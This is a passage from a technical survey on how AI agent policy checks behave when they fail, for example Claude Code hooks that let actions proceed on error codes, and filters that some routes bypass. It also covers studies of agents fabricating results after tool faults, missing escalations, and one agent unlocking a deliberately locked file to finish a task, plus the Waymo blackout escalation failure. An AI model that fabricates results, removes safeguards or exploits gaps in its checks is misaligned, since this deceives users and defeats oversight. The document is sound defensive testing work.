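Add-ons bring their own settings, so an operator who knows only the Kubernetes default may wrongly expect a webhook failure to block a change. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program Kubernetes runs, also uses webhooks to check changes. According to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, which covers version 2.14, it registers them with `Ignore`, which lets a change through if the webhook fails.

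Envoy, a program that relays traffic between services, can call a separate authorisation service to decide whether to let each request through. According to Envoy's *External Authorization*, the setting `failure_mode_allow` defaults to `false`, so Envoy denies requests when the authorisation service is unavailable. Higress' *External Authentication* describes a gateway plugin modelled on this Envoy feature, with the same setting and default.

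Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a different default. Developers can attach hooks, which are commands or services that run automatically at points such as just before a tool call. A hook reports its result through an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. According to Anthropic, code 2 blocks the tool call, while any other error code produces a warning and execution continues. Crosley stresses in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that this includes code 1.

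A Python program returns code 1 when it crashes on an unhandled error. Suppose the shop wrote its refund check as a Python hook and forgot to handle a lost connection to the policy store. The hook would correctly block a $4,000 refund while the connection worked, but during an outage it would crash with code 1 and Claude Code would go ahead with the payment. According to Anthropic's current reference, hooks that call a tool over MCP also let the action proceed if the tool returns an error or its server isn't connected.

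The default makes more sense for hooks that do other jobs. Many only check code style or write a log, and few developers would want a broken style checker to stop their work. Anthropic advises developers to enforce firm rules through Claude Code's permission system instead of a hook, because the filter that decides when a hook runs is not fully reliable. In recent versions, developers can also use the `onFailure` setting to make a failed command or web hook block the action.

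Two research systems use a language model as a safety filter and always block when the filter fails. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter that screens what developers send to coding agents, and *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes one that screens agents' tool calls.

| Software | Setting | Default when the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes webhooks | `failurePolicy` | Block |
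| KEDA webhooks | `failurePolicy` | Carry on |
| Envoy | `failure_mode_allow` | Block |
| Higress | `failure_mode_allow` | Block |
| Anthropic's Claude Code hooks | Exit code; `onFailure` in recent versions | Carry on, except after code 2 |
| PolicyGuard, by Park and colleagues | Part of the design | Block |
| Governed MCP, by Son | Part of the design | Block |

Even when a system blocks by default, a failed check can look the same as a real refusal. *ext auth server*, the documentation for a gateway built on Envoy, lists 403 ("forbidden") as the default code when the gateway can't reach its authorisation server. Envoy also returns 403 for an unauthorised request. Kubernetes handles this better, since its count of rejected changes labels webhook errors separately from webhook refusals. The refund test requires the same distinction.

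These settings also have no effect on a check that is never called. In Claude Code, a hook meant to cover every tool on a server named "memory" needs the pattern `mcp__memory__.*`. If the developer writes `mcp__memory` instead, the hook matches no tool and never runs. Kubernetes can similarly miss a change if the operator configures it to match only one version of an interface and the request arrives through another. Son counted 59 paths by which an agent could reach the operating system, six of which gave access to resources without passing through the filter.

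Before injecting any fault, the tester should send a request that a working policy check must refuse, through every route the agent can use. If a forbidden $4,000 refund goes through while everything is running, that route is missing a check. Disabling the check wouldn't expose this gap, because the refund never depended on it.

### What it costs to block

PolicyGuard looks for passwords, personal data and confidential material in a developer's message before a coding agent's model receives it. A language model reads the message together with a plain-text policy and returns "allow", "block" or "review". PolicyGuard blocks the message if this model takes more than 10 seconds, returns an unreadable reply, gives a decision outside the three options, or can't be reached. Park and colleagues justify this by arguing that a leaked password can't be taken back, while a wrongly blocked message only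 inconveniences the developer.

The evaluation measured how accurately the filter classified messages but did not inject the faults the filter is designed to handle. On 927 test messages, the filter stopped 96.5 percent of those with sensitive content and 3.0 percent of the harmless ones. About 10 percent of the model's replies were not in the required format, and a fallback program extracted the decision from them.

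If PolicyGuard had blocked all of those replies instead, the share of harmless messages blocked would have risen from 3 to about 13 percent, assuming that badly formatted replies were equally common for harmless and sensitive messages. The fallback avoids these extra blocks, but it could misread a garbled reply and turn "block" into "allow". A tester should therefore send it replies that stop halfway or contain both words. The number of extra blocks also depends on the model. Two of the other models that Park and colleagues tried always used the right format, while a third did so only 84.5 percent of the time.

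Time limits involve a similar tradeoff. PolicyGuard's model usually answered in 0.7 seconds, but one reply in 20 took 2.4 seconds or more. With the two-second limit in the refund example, at least 5 percent of its checks would time out even when nothing was broken.

Blocking is more disruptive in Governed MCP because one model serves the whole machine. Son built the filter into the core of an experimental operating system, where an agent can't switch it off. Each tool call passes through six layers of checks. Five apply fixed rules and together take about 11 millionths of a second. The other uses a language model to check whether the call is dangerous, which takes about a third of a second. If the model is unavailable, the system denies every tool call from every agent until the model recovers.

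Son's measurements show that the five fast layers alone would be a poor substitute for the full system. In a test of 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous, the full system caught 30 of the dangerous calls, but it caught only 10 without the model. Continuing to run during a model outage would therefore let through 27 dangerous calls instead of 7.

The model also handles only one call at a time, or about 2.8 per second. If ten agents proposed an action at once, the tenth would wait 3.6 seconds for an answer. With a two-second limit, only the first five would get an answer in time, and the other five actions would be blocked even though the model was working correctly. The queue gives no priority to trusted agents, so a busy untrusted agent can delay all the others.

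A test should examine the log as well as the refusals. Son's published pseudocode writes an audit record before every refusal except the one for an unavailable model. Son states elsewhere that the system records every decision, so the omission may only be a mistake in the pseudocode. If the software follows the pseudocode, it blocks safely but does not meet the refund test's requirement for a recorded reason.

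Operators can make blocking less disruptive by preparing an emergency route. The Kubernetes documentation describes a "breakglass" route that lets specially authorised users skip a webhook. It works without the webhook because Kubernetes itself checks the user's authorisation. In the refund shop, the supervisor has a similar role.

### What published tests break

A few projects have published fault tests of their policy checks. In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) tested a design that splits the check in two. An approval service reviews one exact action in advance and signs a single-use pass for it. Just before the action, a local gate confirms that the pass is valid and matches the request, then marks it as used. Most of the test scenarios involved writing files to cloud storage.

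| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Valid request | Allowed; the file was written |
| Contents changed after approval | Refused |
| Expired pass | Refused |
| Invalid signature | Refused |
| Missing authority | Sent for review |
| Local copy of the policy not yet refreshed | Sent for review; allowed after the refresh |
| Eight processes try to use one pass | One succeeded |
| Eight processes with separate passes share a limit of three | Three succeeded |
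| Crash after the gate's approval but before the action | Retry refused; a separate recovery step completed the action |
| Client discards the reply and sends the request again | The stored file did not change |

All ten scenarios ended as they should, but Wang ran each only once and warns that the results don't measure how often failures occur. Some of the faults were simpler than real ones. For example, Wang moved the clock forward to test an expired pass, and made the client discard a reply it had already received to imitate a lost one. Wang did not test power cuts, damaged storage or a compromised computer.

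None of the ten scenarios shuts down the approval service or the gate's database. Wang lists both failures, along with outdated policy copies and faulty clocks, among the tests a buyer should run before relying on such a system. The campaign therefore tests bad passes and badly timed crashes, but not the loss of the check itself.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, concentrated on missing and outdated evidence. Their checker compares an agent's proposed action with a set of rules, some of which require documents, such as an approved change ticket. It reaches a decision in this order:

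1. If any matching rule forbids the action, deny it.
2. If a matching rule calls for review, a required document is missing or unacceptable, or no rule matches, send the action to a human.
3. Otherwise, allow it.

The checker rejects documents that are out of date, unsigned or contradicted by others. It also doesn't accept weak documents, however many, in place of one that a rule requires. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues generated 60,000 cases, some with forged signatures or actions that no rule covered, and the checker wrongly allowed none. They then removed its protections one at a time.

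| Protection removed | Share of all cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Required evidence | 28.7% |
| Priority of "deny" over other rules | 21.2% |
| Review of actions that match no rule | 12.8% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 6.7% |

The percentages depend on the mix of cases the experimenters chose. The correct answers also followed the same principles as the checker, so a high score was likely. Still, the comparison shows that the protections cover different faults. A checker that handles missing documents well can still make mistakes if it uses the wrong version of the rules.

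Because of this caution, the checker may also escalate acceptable actions. In a smaller test, two people independently judged 150 invented cases based on European Union and Austrian law, and they agreed on every one. They would have allowed 80 of the actions, but the checker sent 30 of those to a human. It again allowed nothing that the reviewers would have stopped. The checker kept running in all these experiments, so they show how it treats incomplete evidence but not what an agent would do without it.

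Microsoft's *Tutorial* on chaos testing, written for its agent governance software, offers four patterns that developers can run themselves:

- **Slow tool.** The code delays each call by a tenth of a second and makes 25 calls. The policy should allow 20 and refuse the rest. The code sets no time limit, so the pattern really tests the cap on calls.
- **Failing tool.** About 30 percent of permitted calls return an error. The policy should still refuse to delete files.
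- **Conflicting policies.** One file forbids deleting files and another, with lower priority, permits it. The refusal should win.
- **Used-up budget.** An agent makes 30 calls in quick succession, and the policy should again stop it after 20.

None of the four patterns stops the policy engine. Each loads the rules successfully and then gets decisions from a working engine. Microsoft mentions missing policies at the start as something chaos testing should cover, but none of the patterns removes a policy.

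Developers could add such a test with the files they already have. In the third pattern, the stricter file refuses any action without a matching rule, while the permissive file allows it. If the stricter file failed to load, the engine would have only the permissive file, which explicitly allows agents to delete files. A developer can simulate this failure by leaving out the line that loads the stricter file. The engine would probably return "allow" without any error.

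### Rules that are out of date, half-loaded or empty

When a file of this kind is missing, the engine still runs and answers promptly, so a setting such as `failurePolicy` never takes effect. Similarly, Son points out in Governed MCP that blocking when the model is unavailable does not help when the model confidently gives the wrong answer. For that case, Son relies on the fixed rules and on a check of the model when the system starts.

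The effect of an empty rule set depends on how the check treats an action that matches no rule. AWS's policy engine would deny every refund. The checker that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built would send every refund to a human. A check that allows actions by default would pay them all. The first two responses are safe, but the log could still be wrong, because "no rule permits this refund" would suggest that the check had applied the shop's rules when those rules had been lost.

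A half-loaded rule set is more dangerous, because losing one rule can make the check more permissive. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues show that, in their design, removing evidence can never turn a refusal or a review into permission. That guarantee doesn't cover removing rules. Without the rule against second refunds, the shop can refund the same coffee machine twice.

Programs can interpret a blank field in several ways. If the refund limit is blank, one program may crash, as Google's did. Another may treat the blank as zero and refuse every refund, and a third may take it to mean there is no limit.

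To test these faults, the tester leaves the policy store running and changes its contents. For each fault, the tester needs a request that would get a different decision under the damaged rules than under the correct ones.

| Fault in the rules | Request to send | Wrong answer to look for | How the pipeline could detect the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules at all | First refund of $400 | "Allow", or a refusal logged as an ordinary one | The number of rules is zero |
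| Rule against second refunds missing | Second refund of $400 on one order | "Allow" | The store announced more rules than arrived |
| Refund limit blank | $4,000 | "Allow" | A required field has no value |
| Last week's limit of $2,000 instead of $1,000 | $1,500 | "Allow" | The store has a newer version |

Once the pipeline detects a fault, it can treat the rules as unavailable and escalate, as it would if the store were down. It could also return to the last complete set of rules, which would have kept Google's service running. That is riskier if the damaged update was meant to tighten a rule, since the old set would still have the looser version.

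An outdated rule set is the hardest to detect, because each rule was once correct. In a separate experiment, Wang gave the ZeroGate software 1,360 requests that it should not have allowed, and it allowed none. A version of the policy without the checks for up-to-date information allowed 240. Wang wrote both the requests and the expected answers, so these numbers don't predict how often a live system would make the mistake.

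A check for outdated rules works only if the pipeline has something current to compare them with. Wang points out that an approval can match the gate's local copy of a policy while both are out of date. The refund test already requires every "allow" to include the policy version, but this shows only which rules the check used, so the tester has to compare it with the version that should have been in force.

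Google has promised to roll out new policy data gradually, with time to detect problems, even when the business urgently wants it everywhere at once. The shop could do the same by giving new rules to one copy of the pipeline and sending it the four requests in the table before updating the others. The delay is a problem when a change is urgent, such as a lower refund limit meant to stop a wave of fraud.

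## What do language-model agents do when their tools fail?

The policy check is ordinary software, so its programmers can decide in advance what it does when the policy store breaks. But the refund agent also uses tools, for example to look up an order or read a customer's history. When one of those fails, the model chooses what to do next. It may try again, use another tool, admit the problem, ask a supervisor or make up the missing information.

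Most experiments on this choice used small or older models. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among the strongest tested, so the best models of late 2026 may do better than the figures below.

### How much does a broken tool damage the work?

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a proxy between an agent and its MCP tools. It can inject six kinds of fault into a call, in roughly the proportions in which users reported them in the discussion threads.

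| What the injector does | Share of the fault mix |
|---|---|
| Returns an error message | 71.2% |
| Replaces about a third of the words or numbers in the reply | 13.7% |
| Never replies | 8.2% |
| Returns the wrong type of data, such as a number instead of text | 4.0% |
| Waits 30 seconds before replying | 1.5% |
| Changes a few characters | 1.4% |

The experimenters gave agents 25 tasks under three conditions: no injector, an injector that passed every call through unchanged, and an injector that caused faults. They used two models and three agent frameworks (the software that runs a model in a loop and carries out its tool calls), and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another model scored the results out of 10. The average score for task completion was 8.08 when the injector changed nothing and 3.23 when it caused faults.

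The drop is less alarming than it looks, because about nine in ten of the faults were permanent and affected every tool call for the rest of the run. Often the agent could not have done the task, and agents got little credit for admitting this. One agent told the user that its map search was unavailable and offered to try something else, which is how a shop would want its refund agent to behave, but it scored 0. Another converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

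The experiment tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, the second of which has about six times as many parameters. With faults injected, the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It also finished slightly fewer of the faulted runs (91.1 percent compared with 95.6 percent), though this could be due to chance. With only two models from one family, the experiment can't show that size never helps.

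The framework changed what the agents did next. The table shows what followed each faulty call.

| Framework | Tried another tool | Tried the same tool again | Stopped calling tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench's planner | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

MCP-Bench's planner prompts the model for a new list of tool calls in every round, which encourages it to try something different. The other two frameworks end the run as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call. Agents in LangChain lost the least quality, but the evidence for a difference between frameworks is weak, partly because the MCP-Bench agents made more calls and so encountered more faults. Still, a team that changes its framework should repeat its fault tests even if it keeps the same model.

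Iannillo and colleagues also read some of the larger model's written reasoning. They found no case where it identified a fault as temporary or permanent. It tended to attribute failures to a badly formatted request, and in one run the model retried the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

### Faults that agents notice and faults they miss

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* describes an experiment that measured separately whether agents detected a fault and whether they recovered from it. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, such as travel booking and share trading. Each run with a fault had only one, and later tool calls worked normally. The analysis covers 1,694 trials, 384 of them without a fault. A judge model that was not told whether there had been a fault assessed whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem.

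| Fault | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter, so the tool rejects the call | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed the three loud faults equally often, although each requires a different response. They missed the wrong value in about four out of ten trials. Even without a fault, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time (top row), which is the baseline for recovery. Only a missing tool clearly made recovery less likely than this baseline.

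The 60.4 percent for wrong values is not very reassuring, because the injector altered the reply but not the underlying records. An agent could therefore tell a customer the wrong balance and still leave the records in the right state. A refund agent that reads $900 instead of $400 may pay $900.

The six models formed three pairs, each with a standard model and a reasoning model from the same family. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. They detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered at about the same rate. Adding an instruction for one pair to check briefly whether each result was as expected made no measurable difference.

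In AgentCheck, Mazumder and Lia tested five agent set-ups on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault. To pass, an agent had to handle the fault properly, for example by reporting a timeout instead of inventing the result.

| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Hostile content (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in each of two set-ups | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
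| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Overall, the agents passed 92 percent of the scenarios with tool errors and 47.5 percent of those with bad data, including outdated, contradictory, irrelevant and empty replies. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three agents presented that figure as current. The other two noticed the year and gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion.

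Retrying fixed timeouts for the Llama agent, and combining all the repairs also raised its score on empty replies from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10. Scores on outdated, contradictory and irrelevant replies barely improved, because none of the repairs checked dates, compared sources or checked whether a reply answered the question.

### When the faulty message comes from another agent

In some pipelines, one agent looks up the order and another proposes the refund. *When Messages Go Wrong* tested teams of agents on 100 tasks, including web shopping and software repair, while dropping, delaying, shortening or corrupting the messages between them. Of 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2 percent failed. That figure partly reflects strict scoring, because a run could fail for missing evidence even if the final answer was right.

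Among the failures with complete records, 20.7 percent were silent, meaning that nothing signalled a problem when the fault occurred. The share was 76.2 percent when messages arrived with some of their content missing, and zero when the message carrying the evidence never arrived. In the refund pipeline, losing the whole order history would probably stop the case, but losing only the line that records an earlier refund might not.

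When a fault occurred, success depended more on how the agents were arranged than on which model they used. In two layouts, the evidence reached the final decision-maker by a single route, and about 3 percent of runs with a fault succeeded. In a third, the agent that gathered the evidence also sent a copy directly to the final decision-maker, and 53.0 percent succeeded. On a matched set of runs, switching to the third layout turned 19.3 to 27.0 percent of failures into successes, while switching models did so for at most 4.5 percent.

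The extra route helped only if the copy was intact and the fault occurred after the evidence had been gathered. It barely reduced silent failures, which fell from 17.6 to 16.6 percent of runs. Resending a corrupted message only repeated the error. To fix silent failures, the receiving agent's software had to check that the required fields were present and fetch fresh evidence if they weren't.

### How often do agents invent the missing result?

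In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) counted invented answers separately from honest failures. They gave four agents 30 tasks that used real files, real databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Each agent had 525 runs with faults.

| Agent | Correct answer | Honest failure | Invented or unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
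| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

DeepSeek and Haiku were correct almost equally often, but when they had no correct answer, DeepSeek gave a false one about one time in six and Haiku about half the time. Reporting only the success rate would hide this difference. The larger Llama model also did better than the smaller one, although these figures don't separate its handling of faults from its general ability.

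The type of fault mattered more than the choice of agent. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3 percent of runs ended in a false answer. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3 percent of runs ended in a false answer and 78.1 percent were honest failures. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

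Most false answers came from agents that had hardly retried. When a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs. It accepted the data and based its answer on it.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked agents 688 questions that each required one exact value, such as an account balance. The agents' tool never returned a usable value. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if the agent gave a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding it. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave dishonest responses in 14.1 percent of cases.

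Nearly all the variation came from how the tool presented the failure. When the tool returned the status "error", the model was never dishonest under the main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, the model was dishonest 45.3 percent of the time. Some of these responses repeated the unusable text as the answer, which a customer would probably recognise as a mistake, but an invented balance of $4,182.30 is harder to spot.

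Sethi and colleagues then told the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. They also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for handling a tool failure.

This success seems to conflict with the experiment in which an instruction to check each result had no effect, but the faults were different. Most of the replies in Sethi's experiment visibly lacked the requested value, while the quiet faults in the other experiment produced believable numbers. Kaynar and colleagues found the same difference when they told agents to report unavailable data and never make it up. False answers fell from 15 to 6 percent when access was refused, but stayed at about 40 percent when the data was partial. An agent can follow such an instruction only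 if it knows that data is missing.

### How often do agents ask for help?

Few of these experiments count escalation separately. Kaynar's "honest failure" includes both agents that explained the problem and agents that gave no answer. Iannillo's category for agents that stopped calling tools includes both those that admitted failure and those that answered from memory. Li's tests of lost replies did count escalations, but those tests concerned actions that might already have taken effect.

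In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) ran a small test of a coding agent. The agent had to fetch data from a service and write the result to a file, but the service refused access. In 12 runs with two Qwen3 models, the agent reported the problem 7 times and wrote a made-up file 5 times. The researchers then had the software that runs the model add a note saying that retrying wouldn't help and that the agent should tell the user. In 12 runs with the note, the agent reported the problem every time and made up nothing.

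Other studies leave the tools working and measure escalation when information is missing or uncertain. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds facts that a task requires. Coding agents have tools for asking the user, but they rarely use them at the right time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares how readily models hand a decision to a human. The escalation thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of a small and a large Qwen3.5 model by 25. Model size did not predict the threshold, so upgrading a model may greatly change how many decisions go to a human. Telling models what errors and reviews cost, and giving them more time to think, brought their choices close to the best possible, though only on tasks with two possible predictions.

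In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct count of missed escalations. They wrote 400 fictional episodes, such as messages from patients, and made some harder by removing a fact, adding an outdated summary, introducing a contradiction or sending a warning sign late. The model could answer, ask a question, decline or escalate to a human. Five small open-weight models missed between 32 and 97 percent of the required escalations, even with a prompt stating that missing one was worse than escalating unnecessarily.

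The models often chose a milder response when they should have escalated. In the cases that needed escalation, Llama 3.2 3B asked a question 70 percent of the time and escalated only 10 percent of the time. Some models named the warning sign in their explanation but still did not escalate. The percentages are rough because one author decided which actions were correct, without review by clinicians. A refund agent could make the same mistake by asking the customer for an order number when the order database is down.

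### Can code outside the model do better?

Zheng and colleagues added a short program that could overrule the model. It calculated a risk score:

*R* = *w*ᵤ(1 − confidence) + *w*꜀*C* + *w*ₘ*M* + *w*ₕ*H*

Confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. *C*, *M* and *H* are 1 if the program finds signs of a contradiction, missing information or high risk, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* set how much each term counts. The program escalated the case if *R* reached a threshold, whatever the model had chosen.

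Missed escalations fell to between 12 and 24 percent, but unnecessary escalations rose from 2 to 7 percent for the strongest model and from 2 to 17 percent for another. The model's stated confidence did not help, since versions of the program without it did as well or better.

The program looked for signs by searching for set phrases, which was a serious weakness. On a separate test, it matched every original phrase and none of the rewordings. It also searched for "arm" followed by "numb" and found them inside "pharmacy, lot number". Code is unreliable at interpreting free text, but many faults in a refund pipeline leave clearer signs, such as an error code, an old timestamp or a verdict without a policy version. Rules based on those signs don't depend on how a message is worded.

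Kaynar and colleagues tried another kind of supervision that combined code with a second, stronger model. The code checked whether the main values in an answer appeared in any tool's output and recalculated some totals. If a check failed, the agent got one chance to revise its answer. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent, and false ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. An earlier version, which only asked the second model whether an answer was invented, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

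Supervision helped least with partial data, where false answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. A total calculated from half a table is consistent with the half that the agent received. To catch this mistake, the software that receives the table needs an expected row count, like the announced number of rules in the policy store.

### What to leave to the model

Code is better suited than models to handling retries, because models retry too little after some faults and too much after others. In one of Woo's experiments, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases when a temporary error appeared in the tool's reply, though repeating it was the right response. Code can retry a fixed number of times and then stop, but Woo and colleagues warn that it should retry only actions that are safe to repeat, such as looking up an order. Retrying a payment safely requires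 the ledger and idempotency key described earlier.

The software that runs a tool should also label the error, because it has the best information about what went wrong. Woo's automatic notes raised success on one set of tasks by 10 to 14 percentage points, even though the software classified only 29.8 percent of the errors correctly. A version given the correct types raised success by another 17 to 19 points.

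Small changes in how the label reaches the model can have a large effect on whether it stops. Llama 3.3 70B normally stopped after 95 percent of errors that it couldn't fix. When the software deleted the failed call from the conversation and attached the label to the user's earlier request, the model stopped in only 2 percent of cases. When the software kept the failed call and put the same label in a new message, the model stopped in 100 percent. Testers should therefore use the same wording and position as the live system.

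A model can be useful for finding another way to get information when a tool fails. When its attempt to write a file in AgentCheck was refused, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked through the folder, read the available files and then correctly reported that it lacked permission. A fixed program could have reported the refusal but not searched for an alternative that nobody had planned for.

That freedom must not include changing permissions. In one test, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the settings of a locked file. DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent because it could unlock the file and continue. They count this as a recovery, which is correct if the file was locked by accident. But if someone had locked it on purpose, the agent would have removed a safeguard to finish its task. The refund agent should therefore be unable to change its own access.

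Models also notice some problems for which nobody wrote a rule, such as the old date on the Indian census. It makes sense to let the model refer additional cases to a supervisor but not to let it cancel a referral that the code has made. For the refund agent, the division could look like this:

| Situation | What the model may do | What code must do |
|---|---|---|
| The order lookup times out | Explain the delay to the customer | Retry twice, then refer the case |
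| The order data is old or incomplete | Refer the case if something looks odd | Check the date and the number of items |
| A tool refuses access | Try another tool that it already has permission to use | Prevent any change to permissions |
| The reply to a payment is lost | Nothing until the outcome is known | Look up the payment and follow the recovery rules |
| The policy check is missing | Nothing that moves money | Hold the payment and refer the case |
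| The model doesn't state whether retrieval succeeded | Answer again with the missing line | Treat the answer as a failed retrieval until then |

The last row uses another result from Sethi and colleagues. When the model's output included a line declaring that retrieval had failed, its answer was honest more than 99 percent of the time, but when it left out that line, it gave an unsupported value in nearly half of cases.

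The policy check must also get its facts independently of the agent. To test this, the tester can make the agent's order lookup omit an earlier refund, then submit a second claim for the same coffee machine. The agent will probably propose the refund because it has seen no record of the first one. The policy check will allow the payment if it relies on the agent's summary, but refuse it if it reads the payment records itself.

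## Does escalation still work when many cases fail at once?

When a tester disables the policy store during one $400 refund, a supervisor gets one extra case, but in a real outage the store fails for every refund at once and all the cases go to the same queue. The same fault can also keep the cases from reaching the supervisors. Two robotaxi companies had this problem on public roads within four months of each other.

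### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo wrote three days later, in a blog post titled *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

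The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation eventually came in faster than staff could answer them. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began parking or recalling its cars.

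Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had per car, so outsiders can't calculate how far demand exceeded capacity.

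Waymo's hotline for first responders, a second human channel, failed at the same time. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls to it from emergency dispatchers, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and the dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 p.m. was still on hold ten minutes later.

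At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck on the same street. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) counts five such texts in three hours. These texts were the city's working backup for the hotline. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so the cars' requests and the hotline were not independent channels.

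Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune, rather than a fault in the cars' software. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Firefighters had to move a Waymo from the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers began calling the hotline at around 3 p.m., although by Waymo's timeline there was little to notice before 5 p.m. Five earlier calls to the hotline, in June 2025, lasted 38 minutes in total and got no effective response.

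### What changed afterwards

Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars that receive this information no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

This reduces the staff's workload instead of adding staff, which is sensible if most of the confirmations were unnecessary. It also makes the cars more likely to carry on instead of escalating. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, although remote staff had approved an unknown share of them.

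The remedy also covers only dark signals. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around San Francisco's fireworks. ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lurie cites reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed". In November, Waymo paused service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

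California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether self-driving cars may use public roads, began work on new rules in 2024 and finished them in April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists two time limits directly relevant to the blackout. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds over a two-way link in the car, and must direct their fleets out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. They must also report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need a human to drive or fetch them. These reports must state whether several of the company's cars got stuck at the same time, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

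The Public Utilities Commission has responded to the blackout mainly by asking questions. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it objected to Waymo's expansion, but the commission's staff ruled that road safety was a matter for the DMV. They approved the expansion on 14 August, after obtaining Waymo's procedures for protecting riders and the public in major disruptions, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), from September, has sections on permits and airports but none on the blackout.

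### The Wuhan outage

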